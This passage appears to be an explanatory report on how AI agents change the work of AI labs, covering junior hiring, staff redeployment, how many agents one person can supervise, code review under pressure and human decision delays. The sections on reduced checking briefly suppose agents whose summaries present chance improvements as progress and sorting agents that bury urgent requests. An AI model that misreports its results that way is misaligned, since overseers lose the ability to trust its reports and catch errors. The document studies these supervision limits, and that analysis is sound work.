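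AI may not be responsible for all of this. Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University, whom the Guardian also interviewed, has found that job markets exposed to AI were already weakening before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Frank points to cuts after the pandemic hiring boom as one alternative cause. For the supply of future researchers, the cause matters less than how many beginners enter the field. The payroll data are also only a rough guide to that supply, since many AI researchers come from doctoral programmes rather than junior office jobs.

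Juniors who do get hired may learn less from their colleagues. In the August 2025 interviews, some Anthropic employees reported fewer chances to mentor others, because people now took their questions to Claude first. Some also worried about losing the deep skills they needed to criticise its code. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was clever in a dangerous way, like something a talented junior might suggest. Only someone experienced would have spotted the problem, and people have usually gained that experience by having colleagues catch such mistakes in their own work.

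Agents could also speed up the training of researchers. Beginners once spent two years running other people's experiments. They can now test their own ideas from the first month and see many more of them fail. A senior engineer at Anthropic said that the tools were making juniors more productive and bolder in the projects they took on. This may be better training than the old kind if judgement comes mainly from seeing how one's own choices turn out, but worse if it comes from close contact with code, data and experienced colleagues. Nobody can tell yet, because the first people to start their careers this way did so only a year or two ago.

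Anthropic has responded to the wider disruption by giving staff shares, tracking which jobs are at risk and moving people into new roles. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that none of these measures directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring, since they help only people the company has already hired. The slowdown's effect on research would take years to appear. If juniors need four years to become senior, a cut in junior hiring in 2026 reduces the supply of senior researchers from about 2030, and that will slow AI research only if it still depends on them by then.

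## Moving existing staff to the tasks AI cannot do

A lab that is currently short of good judgement cannot wait years for its junior researchers to become senior. Its quickest response is to redeploy staff from tasks that agents have taken over to tasks that still need people. The lab doesn't have to recruit anyone, and the people it moves already know its code, its past experiments and each other.

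In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a hopeful scenario in which AI does 90% of a job and "the 10% kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", making them about ten times as productive (Fortune, 2026). A month later, however, he argued that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

### Six hundred engineers join four hundred directors

Suppose a lab has 600 people on engineering and 400 on direction and judgement, such as choosing problems and interpreting results. Neither kind of work can replace the other. Agents then take over all the engineering. Output now depends only on direction, so it doesn't rise until somebody joins the 400. If a moved engineer does *e* times as much direction work as one of the original 400, output is multiplied by

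(400 + 600*e*) / 400

| Effectiveness of moved staff (*e*) | Equivalent staff on direction | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as the 400) | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 (half as good) | 700 | 1.75 |
| 0.25 | 550 | 1.4 |
| 0 (cannot do the work) | 400 | 1 |

The top row is the general cap for automating 60% of human hours. Amodei's tenfold gain is the same cap with 90% of hours automated, so it also assumes that people who move to the remaining work are as good at it as those who did it before.

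That assumption is more plausible if most jobs mix the two kinds of work. If all 1,000 people spent 60% of their week on engineering and 40% on judgement, each could move to full-time judgement by doing more of what they already did, and output would rise 2.5 times without retraining. Real labs are somewhere in between. An engineer who fixes crashed training runs makes judgements about crashes all day, but that practice may not help much in choosing a research problem.

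The example also assumes that agents have taken over all the engineering. If they can do the work of only 300 of the 600 engineers and the lab still moves all 600, engineering falls to half its old level and output halves, despite the added direction. Even if engineers are fully effective in their new role, the lab should move only 120 of them. Engineering and direction then both rise to 1.3 times their old level, and so does output.

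### What makes moved staff effective

AI makes it easier to change jobs. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, engineers reported succeeding at tasks beyond their normal expertise (The AI Report, *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*). *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company's non-technical staff used AI for coding about twice per person per month in August 2025 and 90 times in May 2026. One salesperson spent three to four hours building a business dashboard that would previously have taken engineers several days.

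But these people moved into work that agents do well. A salesperson can produce software because Claude writes it, whereas an engineer who starts choosing research problems gets much less help, because models still perform close to chance when picking between research proposals. AI therefore helps staff most in moving to the tasks where a lab is least short of people.

Training takes time, including time from the experts who are already scarce. Suppose the 600 engineers start with no skill at direction and improve steadily until they match the 400 experts after a year. They are half as effective as the experts on average that year, so output averages 1.75 times its old level. If each engineer also needs a tenth of an expert's time, the lab loses the equivalent of 60 of its 400 experts. Output then falls by 15% at first, recovers after about five weeks and averages 1.6 times its old level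 over the year.

A year is also long compared with the pace of automation, since Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research within six months. A lab could finish retraining its engineers for a task just as agents take it over, so it has reason to retrain them for tasks that people can learn quickly or that agents seem unlikely to learn soon.

Staff who move to directing research also need computing power. With 2.5 times as much direction, a lab can support 2.5 times as many experiments, but if its chips can run only 1.5 times as many, the remaining experiments will have to wait. The moved staff could still be useful by checking proposals and interpreting results, so that fewer experiments were wasted.

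Moving staff into choosing research directions helps most when a lab has many projects that lack a leader. Suppose a researcher picks the better of two options 60% of the time. If nine such researchers vote independently on one decision, the majority is right about 73% of the time. That is a modest gain for nine times the effort, and it would be smaller in practice because colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. If each researcher leads a separate project instead, the group makes nine times as many decisions. Anthropic reports having far more ideas than it can pursue, so it may have room for more leaders, but extra people would add little to a single decision about the next large training run.

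### If a few people have most of the taste

Research taste may be so unequal that ordinary researchers hardly matter, but this reduces the gain from moving engineers to direction only if the lab has already found its best people and put them there. Suppose the best 40 of the 400 people on direction produce half of its value. If the 600 engineers include the same proportion of exceptional people, moving them to direction still raises output 2.5 times.

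Suppose none of the 600 is exceptional but they match the other 360. If the top 40 currently produce half the value, output rises by about 80%. If they produce 90%, it rises by only 17%. The case against redeployment therefore depends on both extreme inequality in what researchers produce and accurate selection of the best ones.

Managers probably can't identify accurately which engineers have good taste. Safety researchers often disagreed about the proposals in the TASTE benchmark, so managers have probably overlooked some engineers who have it. A lab could look for them by giving engineers small amounts of computing power and seeing what they find, which takes less work now that agents can build the experiments. But engineers with poor taste might use chips that better researchers need, which would make their contribution negative.

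### Who has moved at Anthropic

Anthropic's workforce study contains direct evidence of redeployment. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that employees who had worked there for at least a year were 50% more likely to change department in a given month in 2026 than in 2025.

The 50% is a relative increase. If 1% of these employees moved each month in 2025, 1.5% did in 2026, which would raise the share moving in a year from about 11% to about 17%. The figure also applies to only a minority of the staff, because the company tripled in size in a year and at most about a third of its employees could have been there that long. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for roughly nine months.

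Some of the moves would have happened without AI, because a fast-growing company keeps opening teams that need people who know how it works. The figure also does not count anyone who switched from coding to judging results without changing department, which may be the most common kind of redeployment in research.

The study describes a product design team that used to write short pieces of text, including the greetings on Claude's website. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (Tencent Tech, 2026), a Chinese summary of the study, the team built a system in spring 2026 that guided agents in writing them. The team then moved to writing prompts for Claude and tests of its abilities. Both jobs depend on careful wording, so these people probably needed little retraining. They also came from outside research, so if their tests help to improve models, the company gained research hours without hiring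 anyone. This is only one team, though, and writing tests is quite different from deciding what to research.

### Reassignments at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team in the autumn of 2026. It moved the robotics researchers to its main research team and the applied and hardware staff to its product organisation (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). At the start of the year, the company had expected to build robot control on work such as Sora, its video model. But its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, turned out to control robots directly.

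In this case a better model made a specialised research programme unnecessary. The effect on staff is similar to that of agents taking over the programme's tasks. The researchers should be effective quickly because they have moved from one kind of AI research to another. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs and focus on fewer products, so automation may not be the only reason for the move.

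In May 2026, Meta reassigned roughly 6,500 engineers and product managers to a new unit called Applied AI, according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026). Their job was to write coding puzzles and other training problems that Meta's models could not yet solve, a task that was unautomated almost by definition. The unit was as large as the highest estimate of the combined research staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A large technology company can therefore find thousands of extra people for AI research if the work needs only general engineering skill.

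The staff Meta moved to its Applied AI unit had the skill for the job, but many didn't want it. Most learned of the move from a surprise email. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff nicknamed the unit "the gulag" and that even Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". After six weeks the company let people choose whether to take part.

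The teams they left also suffered. Gergely (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reports that infrastructure and product teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to the new work, including people whose knowledge nobody else had. Several outages followed, and one flaw let anyone take over an Instagram account by asking an AI bot to change the account's email address. Meta had also laid off about 10% of its staff in May, so the reassignments were not the only possible cause.

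These moves were part of a wider plan to have agents do much of the company's daily work. By May, internal data suggested the agents were not delivering the hoped-for productivity gains, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Meta seems to have made the mistake in the example above by taking people off work that agents could not yet do.

Meta also found that reorganised staff need managers. Tronco (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* that Meta had moved some managers into the unit as ordinary engineers, and by September was asking some of the unit's staff whether they would like to manage again. Some of the hours a lab frees through automation therefore go into coordinating the people it has moved.

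### Whether meta-work uses up the freed hours

Staff may spend many of the hours that automation frees on the agents themselves. Hochstein relates the workforce study to a central idea of cognitive systems engineering, a field that grew out of safety research in the 1980s. The idea is that automation changes the work people do rather than simply reducing it. At Anthropic, much of the new work is meta-work.

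Meta-work rose from 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Tencent Tech attributes most of the growth to managing agents, which includes writing specifications for groups of agents and having one agent check another. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%. When Anthropic asked staff in April how AI had changed their daily work, a fifth of the answers described a shift from doing the work to managing Claudes, according to Token Runner.

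The 22% is a share of sessions, although Bot Mutiny presents it as a share of employees' time. The two shares can differ because sessions vary in length and people also work without Claude. In some of the sessions counted in the 22%, Claude may do most of the managing, for example by drafting the specification.

If meta-work did take 22% of all hours in the lab of 1,000 people, the equivalent of 780 people would remain for direction. With fully effective staff, output would rise to 1.95 times its original level instead of 2.5 times, so meta-work would cut the gain from redeployment by more than a third. At the infrastructure teams' figure of 29%, output would rise to about 1.8 times its original level.

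But engineers with no research taste can still help by taking on meta-work. Suppose the 400 people on direction spend 22% of their time managing agents, which leaves the equivalent of 312 people for direction itself. If 88 engineers take over all of that managing, all 400 can work on direction full-time and output rises by 28%. This works only if the engineers can brief agents and spot mistakes without constantly asking the people they are relieving.

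Some meta-work also saves time later, unlike answering agents' requests for attention, which has to be done again the next day. Zhou reports that the number of guides Anthropic's staff had written for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500. A good guide takes an afternoon to write and can save people from making the same correction in hundreds of later sessions. Employees have also built an agent that sorts other agents' requests.

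The session figures don't separate these two kinds of meta-work. For every 100 sessions of other work, there were about 11 of meta-work in autumn 2025 and 28 the following spring. The rise could mean that agents increasingly need looking after, or that staff were building tools that had not yet helped. Each session may also have covered more agent work. If the tools do help, people should spend less time on meta-work per hour of agent work, and the lab could then move more of them to direction.

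## How many AI agents one person can supervise

A person who spends 40 hours a week checking on agents can make 480 checks if each takes five minutes. How much agent work those checks cover depends on how long an agent can work usefully between them.

Robotics researchers faced the same problem before companies had AI agents. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* uses the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once.

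### The fan-out formula

Fan-out depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot stays effective after the person turns to something else. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time each round of attention takes. Then

fan-out = neglect time / interaction effort + 1

Suppose an AI agent can work for 30 minutes unaided and each check takes 5 minutes. While that agent runs, the person has time to check six others, so one person can supervise seven. Longer runs raise the number only if the checks stay short:

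| Unaided run | Time per check | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 7 |
| 4 hours | 5 minutes | 49 |
| 4 hours | 20 minutes | 13 |
| 4 hours | 40 minutes | 7 |

In the last row, the agent works eight times as long as in the first, but each check also takes eight times as long, so an hour of human attention still covers six hours of agent work. More autonomy saves human time only if checking time grows more slowly than output.

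Checking time can grow more slowly than output when one measurement shows whether the work succeeded. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut a class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. A person could judge much of that work by watching the error rate, without studying every fix. Checking time can also grow faster than output. If an agent misreads its instructions after ten minutes, everything it does in the next four hours may be wrong, and the person has to work back through it to find the original mistake.

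Neglect time alone is a poor target. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot can be left alone for longer but gets no more done. They also describe a robot that would work independently for a long time if its operator first wrote the instructions in formal logic, but writing them could take more time than the autonomy saved. A researcher who spends an hour on a detailed brief so that an agent can run overnight makes a similar trade.

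### Why the real number is lower

The formula applies to someone who only supervises. In the first example, a researcher who spends half the week supervising could keep three or four agents working instead of seven.

The fan-out measure also assumes that agents need attention only when something requires it. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that it ignores false alarms. If each 30-minute run brings one needless five-minute interruption as well as the necessary check, fan-out drops from seven to four. Hochstein quotes an engineer at Anthropic who complained that agents ask for help with a juice box as urgently as if they had cut a finger. The person has to look at each request to find out whether it is urgent.

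Supervising more agents also makes each check longer, because the person has to remember what every agent was doing. Suppose each agent adds half a minute to every five-minute check. The limit then falls from seven agents to five with 30-minute runs, and from 49 to 18 with four-hour runs. This effect removes more of the theoretical gain when runs are longer.

One person can supervise more agents when the agents are more reliable. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude judged these sessions and counted a success only if the user had not needed to correct the agent. If checking a four-hour run takes 10 minutes when it succeeded and 70 minutes when it failed, that improvement would cut the average check from 54 minutes to 24. One person could then supervise about eleven agents instead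 of five.

Interaction effort is hard to time because most of it is thinking, so Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* calculates it from quantities that are easier to measure. By the formula above, a researcher who can keep five agents usefully busy, each for an hour at a time, must spend about 15 minutes on each check. A lab could find the maximum number of agents per person by giving people more agents until the amount of good work stopped rising. Counting how many agents people start would not measure this, because anyone can start an agent and never look at the result.

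### Four hundred hours of reading

Anthropic's workforce study estimated that reading a week of agent output would take 424 hours per person in engineering and research. Even legal and policy staff would need 26 hours, according to Hochstein. Wilmers and colleagues assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, the unit of text a language model produces. At that speed, reading for 424 hours would cover about 6.4 million words and take more than ten working weeks. The estimate covers only interactive sessions, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, so output from agents that run in the background would add to the reading time.

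Nobody needs to read all of this. Much of what a coding agent writes is working material, such as commands, drafts it later replaces and code that an automatic test can check. Similarly, a manager doesn't read every message that employees send each other. The 424 hours therefore measure how much text agents produce, not a shortfall in supervision.

By this estimate, an engineer with ten hours a week for reading can cover about 2.4% of the text, so people have to be selective about what they read. Some of the text takes longer than the estimate allows, because 250 words a minute is a speed for ordinary prose, and checking whether code is correct is slower. Anthropic's research organisation has 19 agent hours per human hour, and at that ratio even someone who only supervised would have about three minutes for each hour of agent work.

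### Code review under pressure

Software companies have long required a second person to read new code before it joins the main codebase, so code review is a good place to look for a shortage of human attention. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It warned that human review "will become the bottleneck" if people cannot keep up with Claude. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but reviewers have to check the extra code whether or not it is useful.

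More detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month.

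Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with. The typical pull request also got longer, from 35 lines to 61. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
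| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests with written human comments rose by about two-thirds, or roughly a tenth per reviewer. Their share fell only because the total had tripled. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment. This is what one would expect if careful attention were nearly fixed. People gave about as much of it as before, and the extra work got a glance or no human review.

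Pull requests that AI had written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. They did not need more rounds of revision. He et al. think reviewers were spending more effort on them, although AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways the data did not capture.

Less careful review did not visibly harm the code. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary. But these measures don't capture outages or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, so they are stronger evidence against a sudden collapse in quality than against a gradual decline.

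Human review limited this company's output until managers let more code through without a careful human reading, which doubled output. An AI lab could make the same choice, but it would have more trouble noticing the harm. Faulty code in a commercial product tends to annoy a customer, while a fault in an experiment may only produce a slightly wrong score, which researchers then use to choose the next experiment.

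### From writing code to releasing software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for the same limit across more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and software releases by 30%.

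These figures make the gap look slightly larger than it is. Agents that work alone cannot publish a release, so the study counts their effect on releases as zero but includes their commits. With those agents excluded, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which software passes through stages, each combining the previous stage's output with effort at that stage. When AI does the work of a stage, only the output that people review counts. If an hour of review covers ten units of AI work, an agent that produces a hundred units in that hour contributes ten. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the previous stage's output and human effort, equivalent to a ρ of −3.

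If human effort at a stage stays fixed, the gain in output from more code is capped, as it is in a task model where people don't move between tasks. If 1% more code initially raises a stage's output by 0.5%, even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. If the initial increase is 0.9%, unlimited code can slightly more than double output.

These limits depend on the assumption that unreviewed work is worthless, but the company that He and colleagues studied shows that firms do use it. Demirer and colleagues did not time any reviewers. They inferred the human bottleneck from the shrinking gains, which could have other causes. Developers may put more changes into each release, or write code for side projects they never meant to publish, now that doing so takes little effort. The study by Demirer and colleagues is good evidence that a count of code exaggerates progress, but weaker evidence that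 a shortage of reviewers is the reason.

Demirer advises companies to move resources to the late stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software, Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* For an AI lab, the closest equivalent is to have more people check results.

### What it costs to check less

The most direct way to save reviewers' time is to have AI do the reviewing. At Anthropic, Claude reviews every proposed code change. The company ran this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so Claude is a useful addition to human review. But the result doesn't show that Claude would catch the bugs engineers normally catch, which it would need to do to replace them.

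Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding more people, because AI reviewers tend to catch the same problems. Three reviewers who each catch a third of the bugs would together catch about 70% if they worked independently, but only a third if they all caught the same ones.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured this overlap in scientific peer review by having 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts that a human panel criticised, but only 46% of the panel's specific criticisms. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 82% were correct. Replacing one person on a panel with an AI therefore loses little, but replacing everyone loses about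 half of the panel's specific criticisms.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that in a trial at AAAI-26, an AI research conference, 54% of participants found the AI reviews useful, but 49% thought the reviews had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said that an AI review had changed their assessment of a paper. Reading an AI review also takes attention, so the review saves time only if somebody then reads less of the original work.

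Sampling saves time more predictably. If 50 of a lab's 1,000 weekly code changes contain a fault, a reviewer who reads 100 at random will find about five. That gives a rough idea of the fault rate, but about 45 faulty changes go unreviewed. If a single change would ruin a training run, the sample has a 90% chance of missing it.

A lab can instead direct its reviewers to the riskiest changes. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that nobody has read. This works only if people can tell beforehand which changes are risky. The fault that crashed tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs came from a routine upgrade, which such a rule might well have exempted from review.

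If agents summarized their output at 1% of its length, the 424 hours of reading would fall to about four. But the agents would then choose what to mention, and models are still worse than experts at judging whether a result is significant. An agent that mistakes a chance improvement for progress will probably report it as progress in its summary. The reader would have to open the full record to catch the error, so a lab that relies on summaries still needs to check some of them against the original work.

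Some Anthropic employees have an agent sort the requests that other agents send them. This could remove many false alarms, which in the earlier example would raise fan-out from four back to seven. But the sorting agent might put an urgent request at the bottom of the list, where nobody sees it in time to prevent harm. Sorting also can't shorten the necessary checks.

With any of these methods, people read less code and get less practice at finding faults in it. Some Anthropic employees already worried in 2025 about losing that skill. If a reviewer who is out of practice needs eight minutes for a check instead of five, the number of agents that person can supervise in the first example falls from seven to fewer than five.

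## Human thinking speed and delays in decisions

A lab that is short of supervisors can hire or train more, but extra people help less when a project is slow because each experiment depends on what someone concluded from the last one. Decision latency, the time a piece of work spends waiting for a person to decide, can delay a project even at a lab with supervisor time to spare.

### One loop of research

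Suppose a researcher improves a training method by repeatedly writing the code for an experiment, running it, studying the result and deciding what to try next. Suppose agents then cut the coding time for each experiment from eight hours to half an hour.

| | Researcher writes the code | Agents write the code |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Running | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Human decision | 2 hours | 2 hours |
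| Whole loop | 14 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Decision's share of the loop | 14% | 31% |

If the lab doubles its staff, it can run a second project alongside the first, but each loop still takes 6.5 hours. Two people who share the decision may need longer than one, because they have to discuss it.

Running the experiment is now the longest step, so the decision is not yet the main limit on this project. If test runs took half an hour, the decision would take up two hours out of three. With a three-week training run, it would take up less than half a percent of the time. Human decisions therefore slow down short experiments the most. Agents are also best at choosing short experiments, at least when there is a clear score, so a lab may be able to remove people from the decisions where they cause the most delay.

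The table assumes somebody is always there to read the result. If the result arrives at 6 p.m. and the researcher reads it at 9 a.m. the next day, the loop takes 21.5 hours, 15 of them spent waiting for the researcher.

A researcher who works from 9:00 to 17:30 can make two decisions a day, one in the morning on the overnight result and one in the late afternoon on the experiment that started at 11:00. That makes ten loops in a five-day week, whereas a week without any waiting would allow almost 26. The agents have still helped more than the table suggests. When the researcher wrote the code, coding filled most of the working day, and the researcher completed only about two loops every three days. The project now moves three times as fast, although each loop is only about twice as fast.

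### Idle agents and busy people

*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that Claude spends 80% of the time in interactive sessions at Anthropic waiting for people, or four hours for every hour of work. If the study counted nights, a session with three hours of work and a twelve-hour overnight wait would be 80% waiting even with no other delays.

A high share of idle time for agents does not necessarily mean that research is slow. Suppose an agent works for 12 minutes and then needs 12 minutes of a researcher's attention. Two agents are enough to keep the researcher fully occupied, and each is idle half the time. If the researcher adds three more agents, each gets attention once an hour and is idle 80% of the time. The researcher handles five requests an hour in both cases, so the same amount of research gets done.

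Each project slows down as the researcher takes on more agents. With two agents, a project gets a decision every 24 minutes, and with five it gets one every hour. Spreading attention over more agents does no harm if the projects matter equally, but it delays the most important one unless the researcher always answers its agent first. Doing so is harder because the agents have no information about what the researcher is busy with. Hochstein connects this problem to a list of requirements for good machine teammates published more than twenty years ago. One requirement was that the machine have a model of what the people around it are doing and intend to do.

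Idle agents can make a project faster because one is free to start as soon as someone decides what to do next.

Decisions also wait for meetings. The median Anthropic employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, while the increase was 16% for technical staff who don't manage anyone. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the overall rise to the company's growth and its hiring in non-technical roles. According to Hochstein, the researchers who conducted the study suspect that engineers now do more strategic work, and people have to talk to each other to settle questions of strategy.

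The increase is small, since someone who used to have ten hours of meetings a week would now have 11.6. But waiting for a time when everyone is free can take much longer than the meeting itself. If a decision needs five people and each is free half the time, all five are free in only one hour out of 32, or about once every four working days. With three people, it would be about once a day. Real calendars are less random, and people move other appointments for something urgent, but the wait grows quickly with the number of people who have to agree. However, an hour's conversation can settle what would have taken three days of messages, so more meeting time doesn't by itself show that decisions are slower.

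### Ten bits a second

Part of the two-hour decision is hard to shorten because people read and think slowly. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 30,000 words in two hours. A decision that depends on more evidence than that takes longer, unless someone condenses the evidence first.

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the information throughput of a human being is about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, they explain the estimate with the example of a typist copying a text. In the next second the typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters, and picking one of them takes ten yes-or-no answers.

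The estimated rate depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the rate covers only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key someone presses but not how hard. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, considers the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but thinks the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious processes such as walking. Choosing an experiment is a conscious task, but the intuition behind the choice may draw on processing that the estimate leaves out.

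Even if the estimate is right, a lab can't use it to work out how long a good decision takes. If a researcher takes two hours to pick one of 1,000 possible experiments, the choice conveys about ten bits, which is one second's worth at the estimated rate. The researcher spends the rest of the time working out which experiment to pick, and no measure of throughput shows how much of that time was necessary.

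The human brain can also do only one thing at a time, and Meister told Scientific American that nobody knows why. This limit matters more for research, because a researcher with five puzzling results has to leave four waiting while thinking about one. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, suggested in the same article that neural engineering may never get around the speed limit on conscious thought. If so, a lab that wants faster decisions has to give people less to read or leave more of the decisions to machines.

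### A company with one week to do a year's research

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses three imaginary companies to explore how much difference faster thinking would make. All three have the same total computing power, 10 million years of work by an H100, a widely used AI chip, but they differ in their staff and in how much time they have.

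| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company with fully automated research. Its 200,000 AI researchers each work 50 times as fast as a person, so the company gets 50 years of work done in one calendar year. Working nights and weekends accounts for a factor of three in that speed.

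The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. If removing that much time and talent slows progress at least tenfold, adding a similar amount should speed it up by about as much. The post's best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speed-up of around 20 times.

The two steps may not be symmetrical. People need time to get started, so a week is worth less than a fiftieth of a year. The post acknowledges this and suggests allowing SlowCorp two weeks. Large training runs are another difficulty, since many take longer than the week SlowCorp has. Readers are supposed to ignore this, but that is hard to do, and a low opinion of SlowCorp may come more from the impossible training run than from the shortage of thinking time.

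A deeper objection is that companies already balance their spending on staff and chips, so greatly increasing only one might help little. Similarly, a wheat field yields much less with a hundredth of its water, but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. The post replies that computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, so researchers have made progress with very different mixes of labour and chips. One commenter objected that the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest models, and that their number has not grown in the same way. AutomatedCorp could run more experiments near the size of its largest models by aiming for smaller ones, but it would give up roughly four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter found this plausible but doubted that anyone could have invented reasoning models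 by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

The 20-fold figure is a guess based on another guess, so it is not a reliable forecast. The comparison is more useful for showing what happens if people keep making the decisions. At ten loops a week, with one decision per loop, a project needs about 500 decisions in a 50-week year. A project 50 times as fast would need 25,000. If people took two hours over each decision and worked in shifts day and night, they could make at most 4,380 decisions a year, one after another, even if the experiments took no time. To match AutomatedCorp's speed, a company would have to leave at least 82% of decisions to AI.

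### How many researchers can work at once

The post already assumes that large teams are inefficient. It treats AutomatedCorp's 50-fold increase in staff as roughly tripling research, the same gain as from the fivefold increase between SlowCorp and NormalCorp. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, goes further and argues that there is a limit to how many researchers can be useful at any given time.

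A second identical factory doubles output, but a second identical research team may repeat the first team's discovery, which is worth almost nothing. Standard growth models allow for some of this duplication, but they assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

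In Trammell's model, useful research effort is whichever is smaller, the amount of labour and computing available or the level of "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. If a lab's methods allow 2,000 researchers to work usefully at once, going from 1,000 to 2,000 helps, but the next thousand add nothing until the methods improve. Similarly, more chips let a lab run more chains of experiments side by side, but shortening each chain takes something like faster chips.

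Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than this ceiling has. If so, hiring more people should still speed up AI research as a whole, even though it doesn't shorten any single loop. The ceiling matters more for AIs because their number can grow much faster.

AI copies have an advantage here because they start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. While research is only partly automated, people do much of the work of dividing tasks and combining results, so the number of agents a lab can use depends partly on how fast its staff can do that.

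Under full automation, the outcome depends on how fast the methods of coordination improve:

- If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the ceiling causes no delay.
- If they lag behind but still outpace technology in general, progress keeps accelerating, only more slowly.
- If they improve just fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

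Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time.

*AgentRxiv* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind, with automated laboratories that share their papers. Three laboratories working in parallel reached performance milestones sooner than one, but they cost about $280 instead of $92 and duplicated some of each other's work. Each paper also took 7% longer because the laboratories were using computing resources at the same time. Three laboratories are too few to find a limit to this speedup, but the results fit the tradeoff Trammell describes, in which parallel work saves some time and wastes a good deal of effort.

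### Ways to hide the delay

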